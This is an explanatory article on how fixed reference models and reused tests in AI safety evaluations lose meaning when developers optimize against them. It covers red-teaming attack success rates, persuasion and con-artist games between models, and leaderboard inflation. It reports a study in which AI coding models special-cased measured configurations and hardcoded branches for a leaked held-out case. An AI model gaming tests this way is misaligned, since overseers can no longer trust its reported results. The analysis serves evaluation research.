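# How fixed reference models in safety evaluations degrade when developers optimize against them

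## What is a fixed reference model in an evaluation, and how can its scores lose their meaning?

An evaluation of an AI model is a test that evaluators can repeat on later models. It consists of a set of prompts or tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Many evaluations also need a second model to write attacks, play the other party in a negotiation, supply a baseline answer, or grade more replies than people have time to read. A *reference model* is a second model that evaluators keep fixed so that they can score other models against it.

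Developers train and choose their next models partly based on the scores, while the reference stays the same. After some rounds of this, a higher score may mean that the model has improved, or only that it suits this reference better.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the guide *Building strong safety evaluations* in November 2026. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to do harm or to help someone else do it. The measure depends on whether the model's answer raises or lowers the chance of harm, and on how bad the harm would be. The definition excludes tests of specific capabilities. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The same results help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round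 of safety training should focus on. Because the results guide training, the evaluation influences the next model it will be used to test.

### Four jobs for a reference model

A *baseline model* is a reference model whose outputs or scores evaluators compare with those of other models. For example, in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen language models. One of the tests uses GPT-4 as its baseline. The tested model writes a case for preferring one debating argument over another, and a grader compares the text with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier for the same argument. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means the model is as persuasive as GPT-4. The original test compared every model's text with every other model's. With the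 fixed GPT-4 text, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

A *fixed opponent* is a reference model, usually an attacker, that tries to make the tested model fail and does not change between tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced an automated red-teaming system, which attacks the company's own safeguards to find their weak points. Anthropic compared it with its earlier bug bounties, which rewarded outsiders for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. An automated attacker like this one or GPT-Red becomes a fixed opponent once evaluators freeze one version and run it against successive models.

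Evaluators usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that make the tested model fail. A lower rate is safer, and 100% minus the rate is the model's resistance. A *static attack* is fixed in advance without regard to the model under test, while an *adaptive attack* is adjusted to a particular model or defence. The same prompts can be adaptive for one model and static for another. In the system card for GPT-4.5 (the report on testing that accompanies a new model), OpenAI (2025) used a set of adversarial prompts that it had generated against a single earlier model, o3-mini. On that set, o3-mini gave acceptable answers only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, 51% for GPT-4.5 and 63% for o1. General weakness does not seem to explain o3-mini's low score, because on another red-teaming set, which OpenAI had created for its deep research agent, o3-mini reached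 61% and GPT-4.5 only 46%. The two sets cover different topics, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with attacks working best on the model they were developed against.

The reference can also be a model that the tested model interacts with. OpenAI's persuasion tests are the clearest case. In MakeMePay, two models converse, one as a con artist and the other as the "mark", who has just received $100 and is told to be rational about it. In MakeMeSay, a manipulator tries to get the other party to say a secret codeword, and wins only if the other party says it first and cannot guess afterwards what it was. For the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the victim in both games and varied the manipulator. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model, and won 72% of the codeword games, compared with 24% for deep research. These are capability tests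 by Anthropic's definition, and a high score is the worrying result.

OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the framework these tests served. The GPT-4.5 card had already said the company was reconsidering its approach because real influence operations depend on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated exposure as well as persuasive writing. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the company's rules for tracking severe risks and left it to usage restrictions, misuse investigations and the document that sets out how its models should behave. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new rules, lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability,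 cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests under the same three.

The games are still in use elsewhere. A public version, *Make Me Pay*, runs on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. Dementaviciute and colleagues included both games among their nine tests in 2026, but they used GPT-4.1-mini as the victim, so their figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

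Finally, a *judge model* grades the tested model's outputs. For long-form questions about biological threats, OpenAI had o1-preview grade GPT-4.5's answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI then compared these grades with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted both the rubrics and the grader based on the expert's comments.

### What the score depends on, and why evaluators hold the reference fixed

The score of a tested model *m* against a reference *r* on a set of prompts *D* can be written

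$$S(m; r, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(m, r, x)\,]$$

where *s* is the result of one trial on prompt *x* (say, 1 if the model resists the attack and 0 if it fails). The expectation is there because models do not answer the same way every time. If a test has both a counterpart and a judge, *r* stands for the pair. People tend to quote the result as though it were S(m), a property of the model alone.

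A model's score can depend heavily on the reference model and the task. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured how far GPT-5.4 could persuade three other models. In one set of runs, the estimated effect was 0.46 against GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.16 against Gemma 4-31B and 0.00 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator who had used only Sonnet as the reference would have found no persuasive power. In a second set of runs, the same pairings gave 0.39, 0.25 and 0.23, so the gap between references also depends on the setting. Rankings can change a lot with the task too. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same persuadee and judge wherever their nine tests needed them, but the eight reliable tests still agreed only weakly on how to rank the fifteen models (a mean rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

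Given all this, holding *r* fixed is the sensible thing to do. Cost is one reason. A persuadee has to answer in every conversation with every tested model, and Dementaviciute and colleagues chose a cheap model without extended reasoning because it had to serve in seven of their tests. Repeatability is another: they pinned both reference models to dated snapshots, so that somebody else can call on the same ones. Above all, a fixed reference makes a comparison interpretable. In three of the original tests each model had played its own victim, which mixes up how persuasive a model is with how easily it gives in. With a common victim, the difference

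$$S(m_2; r, D) - S(m_1; r, D)$$

reflects the two tested models and sampling noise. If *r* and *D* stay put for years, the same subtraction compares this year's model with one from three years ago. "Safer than its predecessor" is a claim that this difference has the right sign.

Changing the reference model may also affect rankings less than score levels. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their persuadee with a Claude model in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers used released models without tuning any of them to either persuadee.

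### How a score loses meaning although the reference never changes

Suppose the weights of *r* are frozen and every run is faithful. The score can still stop meaning what it used to.

Developers may tune their models to *r* deliberately, by training on the reference's attacks or grades, or unintentionally, by testing twenty versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Either process favours any habit that works on this reference, whether or not it works on anyone else. The GPT-4.5 results include such a habit, though nothing suggests that OpenAI trained for it. GPT-4.5 tended to ask GPT-4o for only two or three dollars out of the hundred, which won it the highest rate of payments but less money in total than deep research collected. A developer selecting on the payment rate would have favoured these small requests, and would have learned little about whether a person, or a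 model that is harder to persuade, would also pay.

The reference may also fall behind the field. An attacker that was state of the art two years ago is a poor substitute for today's attackers, so a model's score against it can be accurate without showing how well the model resists current attacks. An outdated reference may also be too weak to tell strong models apart. Dementaviciute and colleagues concede that a weak persuadee can compress the differences among strong persuaders, because a test that nearly every persuader passes can't distinguish the good ones from the very good ones.

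Scores can also lose their meaning when models get close to the maximum, because the test may no longer show differences between them. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes GPT-4o and the o1 models as close to perfect on the company's standard test of refusing disallowed requests, and OpenAI had built a harder "challenge" set to measure further progress. The GPT-4.5 card reports that o1 and GPT-4.5 both scored 0.99 on the standard test, but on the challenge set o1 scored 0.92 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.85.

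When a high score signals danger, the same problem affects low scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game that Dementaviciute and colleagues set it, yet it ranked among the top two models on four of their five tests of honest persuasion. A developer could reduce a model's score on such games to zero by training it to decline them, without reducing its ability to persuade.

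These problems often occur together, but they need different fixes. Harder prompts address a ceiling, and a stronger attacker addresses an outdated one. Neither helps much with tuning if developers then optimise against the replacement in the same way.

### When the reference itself changes

A reference can also look fixed when it isn't, because providers update models without changing their names. This is a separate fault from the ones above, though people easily confuse them. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* takes its comparison values for live models such as GPT-4o from the latest versions of those models, so its "GPT-4o" column may describe a different system from the "GPT-4o" column in an older card. Scoring rules also change. For one coding test in the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reused earlier models' results from previous cards, although it had since corrected some faulty grading. It estimated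 that the earlier models might gain one to five percentage points under the corrected version.

In the notation, *r* has become *r* at time *t*, and subtracting an old score from a new one mixes a change in the evaluated model with a change in the reference model. Dated snapshots prevent this for as long as the provider keeps serving them. Once the provider withdraws a snapshot, the old scores remain available, but new models can't be added to the series. A baseline of stored text, like the GPT-4 arguments above, avoids this problem because nobody has to run GPT-4 again. Good version control prevents this class of problem but doesn't address tuning, ageing or ceilings.

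### A toy case

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model resists an attacker in 60% of attempts. The developer then gives the model a round of safety training on that attacker's attempts, and resistance rises to 95%. The developer also has a *holdout*, which is test material kept out of training and used only for measurement. Here, the holdout is a group of attackers that the model was not trained against. The model's resistance to them rises from 60% to 65%.

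In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends examining any safety evaluation as one would a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports.

The 95% score measures how often this model resists this attacker on these prompts. It is evidence that the training worked against that attacker, which is useful to know if real users are copying the attack. The developer can also rerun the test to check that later versions have not lost the defence. The score does not support the broader claim that the model resists attacks 95% of the time, because failures fell from 40% to 5% against the known attacker but only from 40% to 35% against unseen ones. Of the 35 points gained against the known attacker, 30 are therefore a *reference-specific gain*, the part of an improvement that appears against the known reference but not against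 fresh ones.

The 65% holdout score better predicts how the model will perform against new attackers, provided they resemble those in the holdout. Because the score is an average, it could look good even if one attacker succeeds every time. If the holdout attackers use static attacks, the score is also little evidence of how the model would perform against someone who studies it and adapts.

The five-point gain is also less certain than it looks. With 200 independent attempts before training and 200 after, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.5 to +14.5 points, so the training may not have improved anything. With 2,000 attempts each time, the interval narrows to between 2 and 8 points. Even that is too narrow if the attempts come from four or five attackers, because attempts by one attacker tend to succeed or fail together, and the sample of attackers is tiny however many prompts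 they send.

The holdout also stops being a true holdout once the developer uses it to choose between models. If the developer sees the 65%, tries three more training recipes and keeps whichever does best against the same held-out attackers, the next score it reports will be a little too high.

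## How quickly does a fixed test wear out when developers keep reusing it?

How far a score overstates the true rate depends on how often the developer reuses the test and what it does with the scores. Suppose the original recipe and the three new ones are equally good, and each resulting model faces 2,000 independent attempts. Luck moves each score up or down by about one percentage point, so the best of the four will average about one point above the true rate. With 200 attempts, the excess is about 3.5 points. This is the mild case, because the developer uses the scores only once, to pick a winner. A developer who spends months repeatedly testing recipes and using the scores to design the next one can push the score much further from the true rate.

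*Adaptive overfitting* is a rise in score on a reused test that does not appear on fresh tests of the same kind. It happens when developers use earlier scores to guide later choices. Most of the theory and nearly all the measurements concern ordinary test sets, which are long lists of items with hidden right answers and no reference model. These are easier to study because researchers can often collect fresh items from the same source and check the old scores against them. In the worst case, a participant can ruin a 1,000-item test with a few hundred submissions, but two of the most heavily reused image benchmarks remained largely reliable for almost a decade.

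### Two rates of error

Take a test of *n* items, drawn at random from all the items that matter, and a developer who fixes *k* models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound on the chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε:

$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For a single model, the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the test gets longer. The bound simply adds up that chance over the *k* models. Accepting a 5% risk and solving for ε gives

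$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

On a test with 1,000 items, one model's score should be within 4.3 points of the truth. If 100 models are tested, all their scores should be within 6.4 points, and for a million models the margin is 9.4. The largest error grows like √(log *k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of models and *n* is the number of items, so it grows very slowly once *k* is in the hundreds. A developer who writes down every candidate model in advance can therefore test a very large number of them.

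The bound assumes that a model's answers don't depend on which items landed in the test. Earlier scores carry information about those items, so a model that the developer built using those scores no longer meets this condition. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe the general problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They note that the textbook advice is to collect fresh data for every new procedure, but people reuse their holdouts because fresh data is so expensive. If the test's owner reports exact scores, the number of items needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of questions asked, rather than with its logarithm, as it does when the questions are fixed in advance.

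When developers use earlier scores to choose what to submit next, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. On a 1,000-item test, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions can therefore roughly triple the error. If the models were all fixed in advance, the same increase would add less than one percentage point to the margin of error.

### The majority-vote attack

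Blum and Hardt describe a simple procedure that reaches the faster rate without any model, training data or knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the participant sees only the overall score of each submission. The participant submits *k* random answer sets. Whenever a set scores below half, the participant flips every answer in it, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The final submission gives, for each question, the answer that most of the sets now contain. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sets that score below half. Flipping them makes use of every submission.)

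A random set gets 500 questions right on average, give or take about 16. After flipping, the average set gets between 512 and 513 right, so on any one question it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx 0.513$$

That edge is tiny, but the votes add up. As *k* grows, the right answer's expected lead over the wrong one grows in proportion to *k*, while the random scatter grows only like √*k*. The majority's apparent accuracy is therefore roughly

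$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the simpler form on the right holds while *k* is well below *n*. For *n* = 1,000 this gives:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
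| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

Keeping the best random submission raises the score at the slow rate, to only 56% after 10,000 tries. The vote raises it at the fast rate, which depends only on the ratio of submissions to questions. A test with ten times as many questions therefore takes ten times as many submissions to inflate by the same amount.

The true accuracy stays at 50% because the participant has learned nothing that helps with new questions. In Blum and Hardt's trial, 4,000 of the 12,000 answers in the hidden key counted towards the public score. The vote's public score rose with the number of submissions, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at the level of guessing. The random submissions do not depend on one another, so the participant adapts only once, at the end.

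Nobody would do this with random answers by accident, but people do something similar in good faith. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the procedure resembles selective ensembling, in which a developer keeps the models that scored well and combines their predictions.

The attack does not carry over directly to a test of resistance. The developer already knows that the model should resist every prompt, so there is no answer key to learn from the scores. But over many rounds, the developer can still use the scores to learn which variants happened to pass on these particular prompts.

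### What fresh tests showed

If reuse did this much damage in ordinary research, it should have shown up in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-classification benchmarks. By 2019, researchers had competed on them for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the same images used to compute their reported scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, gave crowdworkers the original labelling task, and kept 10,000 images. They then ran models published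 over a decade on the old and new sets.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. This looks like the damage the theory warns about, but a drop can also come from harder images or from chance:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \text{adaptive overfitting} + \text{difference in difficulty} + \text{sampling error}$$

Chance accounts for at most about one percentage point of the drop with 10,000 images. To separate overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared the models with each other. Later models generally lost less, although they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. If adaptation had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, and gains on the old test should have come with smaller and smaller gains on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with 1.69 extra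 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the old ImageNet images to 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Difficulty explains the drop better. The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many crowdworkers had to agree that a photograph showed its label. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the version with the least agreement, 3 points lower on the middle one and 2 points higher on the one with the most.

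However, the slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Strong models have more room to differ on a harder test, so a slope above one can appear even if every model is affected equally. Recht and colleagues found that their data fit a straight line better on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and an older method 13 points behind it both lose 0.45 units, as they would on a uniformly harder test. On ImageNet, the best model loses 0.36 units and AlexNet 0.31, a difference equal to about one and a half points of accuracy for the best model. This could reflect a little adaptive overfitting, although sampling error could explain most of it. The researchers also concede that reuse might have inflated every model's old score by roughly the same amount, which their comparison could not detect. Detecting it would require new items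 from exactly the same source as the old ones.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public score while the contest runs, and the private score decides the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a large gap between the two scores.

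In 2015 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting through test reuse, pointing to particular contests and to complaints on the platform's forums. Four years later Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of it. In nearly all of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, which they examined most closely, public and private scores rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where adaptation should be worst, any overfitting was typically less than a percentage point.

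One speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions for 3,171 public items. At nearly eight submissions per item, the majority-vote attack would get almost everything right on a yes/no test. The contest is only loosely comparable to that attack, because the entries came from many separate teams and nobody could combine all their scores. Still, the leading entries showed no such inflation on the public items, and did slightly better on the private ones.

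Roelofs and colleagues do not rule out overfitting. In most of the contests they tested in detail, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, and the significance test treats submissions as independent when many are near copies.

Five of the 34 contests had unusually large average gaps. In one, the split between public and private items was not properly random. Three had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, all from recordings of seven people's brain activity. The fifth is the most relevant to evaluations with a reference model, because thousands of attacks can also come from a few attackers. Based on the accuracy contests, the researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum,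 presumably items that do not share a few common sources.

### Why the damage stayed small

Researchers' models agree with one another far more often than random answer sets do. The majority vote works because random sets disagree on half of the questions, so each new score adds information. Mania and colleagues took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often the two models in each pair were both right or both wrong about the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors.

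This similarity reduces the chance differences between models' scores. If two equally good models differ on only 15% of images, their scores on a 50,000-image test will typically differ by about 0.17 percentage points through chance alone. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.28. According to Mania and colleagues, a developer could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet before any score was likely to be more than one point off, even without allowing for similarity. Allowing for it raises the number roughly fourfold. But both numbers apply only to models fixed in advance. Their theorem for adaptive choices needs a further assumption about every model the developer might have built, and their measurements do not test that assumption.

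A test also wears out more slowly when its questions have more possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes/no question, but reveals very little on a question with 1,000 possible labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with *m* equally likely labels, the number of submissions a participant with no prior knowledge needs to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least roughly in proportion to *m*, as long as the number of submissions is small compared with the length of the test. In the paper's strongest attack on ImageNet, which used a good existing model to narrow down the likely labels, 5,000 submissions raised the score by about 3 points.

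This helps explain ImageNet but cannot be the full explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten labels. The 40 Kaggle contests scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two-way classification, also looked much like the other contests. A resistance test has no such protection, since the developer has no hidden label to guess.

Blum and Hardt suggest a third reason, which is that researchers may ignore small differences between scores. Researchers who do this would in effect be following Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a scoring rule that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, and noise in the scores would influence their choices less often. Recht and colleagues could not tell from their data whether this habit or the limited variety of models mattered more.

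### Tuning directly on the test

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five small image and text benchmarks. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training, and trained a model with each. They then picked one winner using a separate validation set and another using the test set itself, and compared the two winners' test scores.

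Choosing on the test set raised the average score on CIFAR-10 by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the type of network. The gain was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small benchmark designed for controlled experiments, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, which tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing without the test set led to the same combination, so there was no gain. The ranking of the eight networks stayed the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, but on MRPC two adjacent networks with nearly equal scores swapped places.

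This is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the 2,000 newer images from the 2019 replication, the advantage of choosing on the test set could no longer be distinguished from noise, although a difference of a tenth of a point is hard to detect with so few images.

Inflation was small in this experiment even though the selection rule took the top score, however small its lead. This is also evidence against the idea that caution about small improvements keeps inflation low. Similarity between models seems the better explanation, because the same combination of settings often scored highest on both sets.

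The result is less reassuring about long campaigns because random search draws all 30 combinations independently and uses the scores only for the final choice. It therefore tests the slow rate of error and provides little evidence about the fast one. The researchers acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps, and that inflation can build up when many groups reuse the same test. The stable rankings also depend on everyone tuning on the test. If one developer does so and its competitors do not, it still gains an unfair advantage of about a point on the smaller benchmarks.

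Developers of language models face the same problem when they search for a good prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the winning prompt's score on the items used to select it from the score a developer should expect on fresh items after running the whole search and deploying the prompt it returns. They call the difference the winner's curse. In simulations, and in experiments with eleven open-weight models on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winning prompt's score on the selection items could be too optimistic, and reporting it could even change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

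This is also adaptive overfitting, since the excess comes from choosing a candidate and reporting its score on the same items. Zhang and colleagues propose freezing a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and evaluating it on a separate pool of items. Their method splits the pool many times, each time weighting the candidates by their scores on one part and measuring the result on the other. Their guarantees apply only after the search ends, so they don't show how quickly a long search wears out the items that guide it.

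### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it allowed some companies to test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

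They entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute to a score. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is not unusual. This random variation lets a company raise its reported score by choosing the best of many entries. If it entered 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, the top one would score about 20 points above its true level on average. That gain would be entirely adaptive overfitting, and it would arise even though users keep asking new questions, because each variant's score rests on a limited number of votes.

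Meta's variants presumably differed, in which case part of the gain is real. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants of varying quality raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On the actual leaderboard, two different versions of one Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. A company that picks the better of two such versions may well have found one that Arena's users like more, and fresh votes would confirm it. The simulated gain combines real differences in quality with luck, so it doesn't measure adaptive overfitting alone.

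The study's largest effect came when Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of questions like those Arena's users ask, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The researchers describe this as overfitting to Arena, but it is not adaptive overfitting as defined here, because the gain also appears on fresh questions of the same kind. The model has become better at one site's questions, so more votes from that site would only confirm the improvement. A developer would need a different kind of test to find out how narrow it is.

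### Programs that recognise the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports much larger failures. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and revised them over several rounds. An automatic loop kept a revision whenever it scored better on a few measured configurations, such as particular grid sizes. After the last round, Gallego ran the surviving program on one held-out configuration that the loop had not used. Of 53 programs that had beaten the starting version by at least 5% on the measured configurations, 16 failed to do so on the held-out one.

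Gallego examined all 16 programs. Nine had special handling for the measured configurations but not for the rest. One of these, by Opus 4.7, ran about eight times as fast as the starting version on the measured cases but 10% slower on the held-out case. Two programs, including one with a 36-fold measured speedup, gave wrong results on cases that the feedback never covered. Three relied on a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes. The last two were harmless because the starting program was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out case, so no program could have run much faster.

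The models were not told to game the test and never saw results from the held-out configuration. But the instructions for three tasks disclosed that configuration by mistake, and four winning programs contained a branch written specifically for it. These programs passed the final check, so the count of 16 understates how much the programs were fitted to the test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, such branches disappeared.

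Little of this is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. The speedups on the measured configurations are real and, unlike a lucky score, would recur on every rerun. Many of the held-out configurations also differed in kind from the measured ones, so a program can fail on them because the task has changed. Some used a different cryptographic standard, and one replaced evenly spread data with heavily skewed data. Most of the 16 failures are better described as cases of reference-specific gain, where the measured configurations are the known reference.

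The failures on new grid sizes are the most similar to failures on a fresh test of the same kind. GPT-5.5's program for the Ising model, a physics simulation on a grid, had separate code for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide. On a grid 1,536 cells wide, the program was 12% slower than the starting version.

Gallego connects these results to the √(*k*/*n*) rate by treating the measured configurations as the *n* test items and each decision to keep or reject a revision as one of the *k* pieces of feedback. On a test with 50,000 images, ten decisions could shift a score by only about a point. With three grid sizes as the test items, ten decisions give √(10/3), which is greater than one, so the bound doesn't limit how misleading the score can become.

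## Why is a single fixed opponent easier to overfit than a large fixed test set?

A test with three grid sizes is obviously small. A safety test with one fixed attacker can look large because it may contain 1,000 prompts, which is a large sample of what that attacker does. But the test includes only one attacker, so as evidence about attackers in general it is an even smaller sample than the three grid sizes.

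### A thousand prompts, one attacker

Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on average, but its failure rate varies between attackers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An evaluator who picks *J* attackers at random and uses *n* prompts from each will estimate the average with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{Jn}}$$

Here σ*ₐ* is the 15-point spread between attackers, and σ*ₚ*, about 47 points, is the spread of single pass-or-fail results for a given attacker.

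More prompts per attacker shrink only the second term. With one attacker and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 15.1 points. With 100,000 prompts it is 15.0, the minimum for one attacker. Splitting the original 1,000 prompts among nine independent attackers lowers it to 5.2. Nine personas of one language model would lower it less, because they probably behave alike in most ways and so aren't independent.

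The 15 points are only an illustration, but results do vary with the attacker's approach. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyses about 20,800 simulated attacks on five target models. Accounting for the target raised the variance of the predicted results from 0.228 to 0.293, while accounting for the wording and subject of the instructions raised it only to 0.243. By that measure, the instructions matter less than a quarter as much as the target, although the paper concludes that they matter nearly as much.

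### Choosing a model by its results against one attacker

The standard error describes the uncertainty before anyone tunes a model to the test. Tuning adds a bias that more prompts don't remove.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. The versions differ in general resistance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each version is also unusually good or bad at resisting particular attackers, again with a standard deviation of 4 points. If all these differences follow a normal distribution, the winner's average lead over a typical version breaks down like this:

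| Test used to choose the winner | Lead in score | General resistance | Specific to the attackers used | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, 1,000 prompts | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| One attacker, unlimited prompts | 10.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Nine attackers, 1,000 prompts in all | 8.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Testing against a single attacker with unlimited prompts eliminates luck, but it slightly increases the gain specific to that attacker, because with less noise the developer selects more accurately for whatever works against it. Testing against nine attackers produces a smaller lead, but most of that lead is real improvement.

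Fresh prompts from the same attacker would not reveal overfitting to that attacker, because the gain specific to it would appear on them too. Bounds from the theory of test reuse are little help for the same reason. They limit the gap between a score on the test items and a score on fresh items from the same source. The attacker is part of that source, so the bounds don't cover a different attacker.

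Even the nine-attacker calculation assumes that future attackers come from the same population as the nine. A real attacker may study the model first and then choose a method that works against it. Against such an attacker, the worst case matters more than the average over attackers.

### The best reply to one opponent

*Exploitability* is how badly a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as

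$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v - u(\sigma, b(\sigma))$$

where σ is the player's strategy, *b*(σ) is the best possible reply to it, and *u* is the player's average result against that reply. The value of the game, *v*, is the average result that a perfect player can guarantee. A player with an exploitability of zero can guarantee it too.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is zero. Suppose the fixed opponent always plays rock. A player that chooses at random breaks even against it and has an exploitability of zero. If the player trains against this opponent, it will learn to play paper every time and win every game. But it would then lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability rises to 1, the maximum.

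Even partial training against the rock opponent makes the player more exploitable by as much as it improves the player's result. If the player chooses paper with probability *p* (more than a third) and splits the rest equally between rock and scissors, its average result against the rock opponent is (3*p* − 1)/2. Its exploitability, which is its average loss to an opponent that always plays scissors, is the same.

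This happens because the game is *intransitive*, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. In a fully transitive game, one strong opponent would be a good test, because anyone who beats that opponent also beats everyone the opponent beats.

A safety test isn't exactly a game of this kind, and nobody knows its *v*. The nearest equivalent to exploitability is the highest success rate that any attacker could reach within a given budget. Evaluators can't calculate this rate for a language model, and the success rate of any attack they find is only a lower bound on it.

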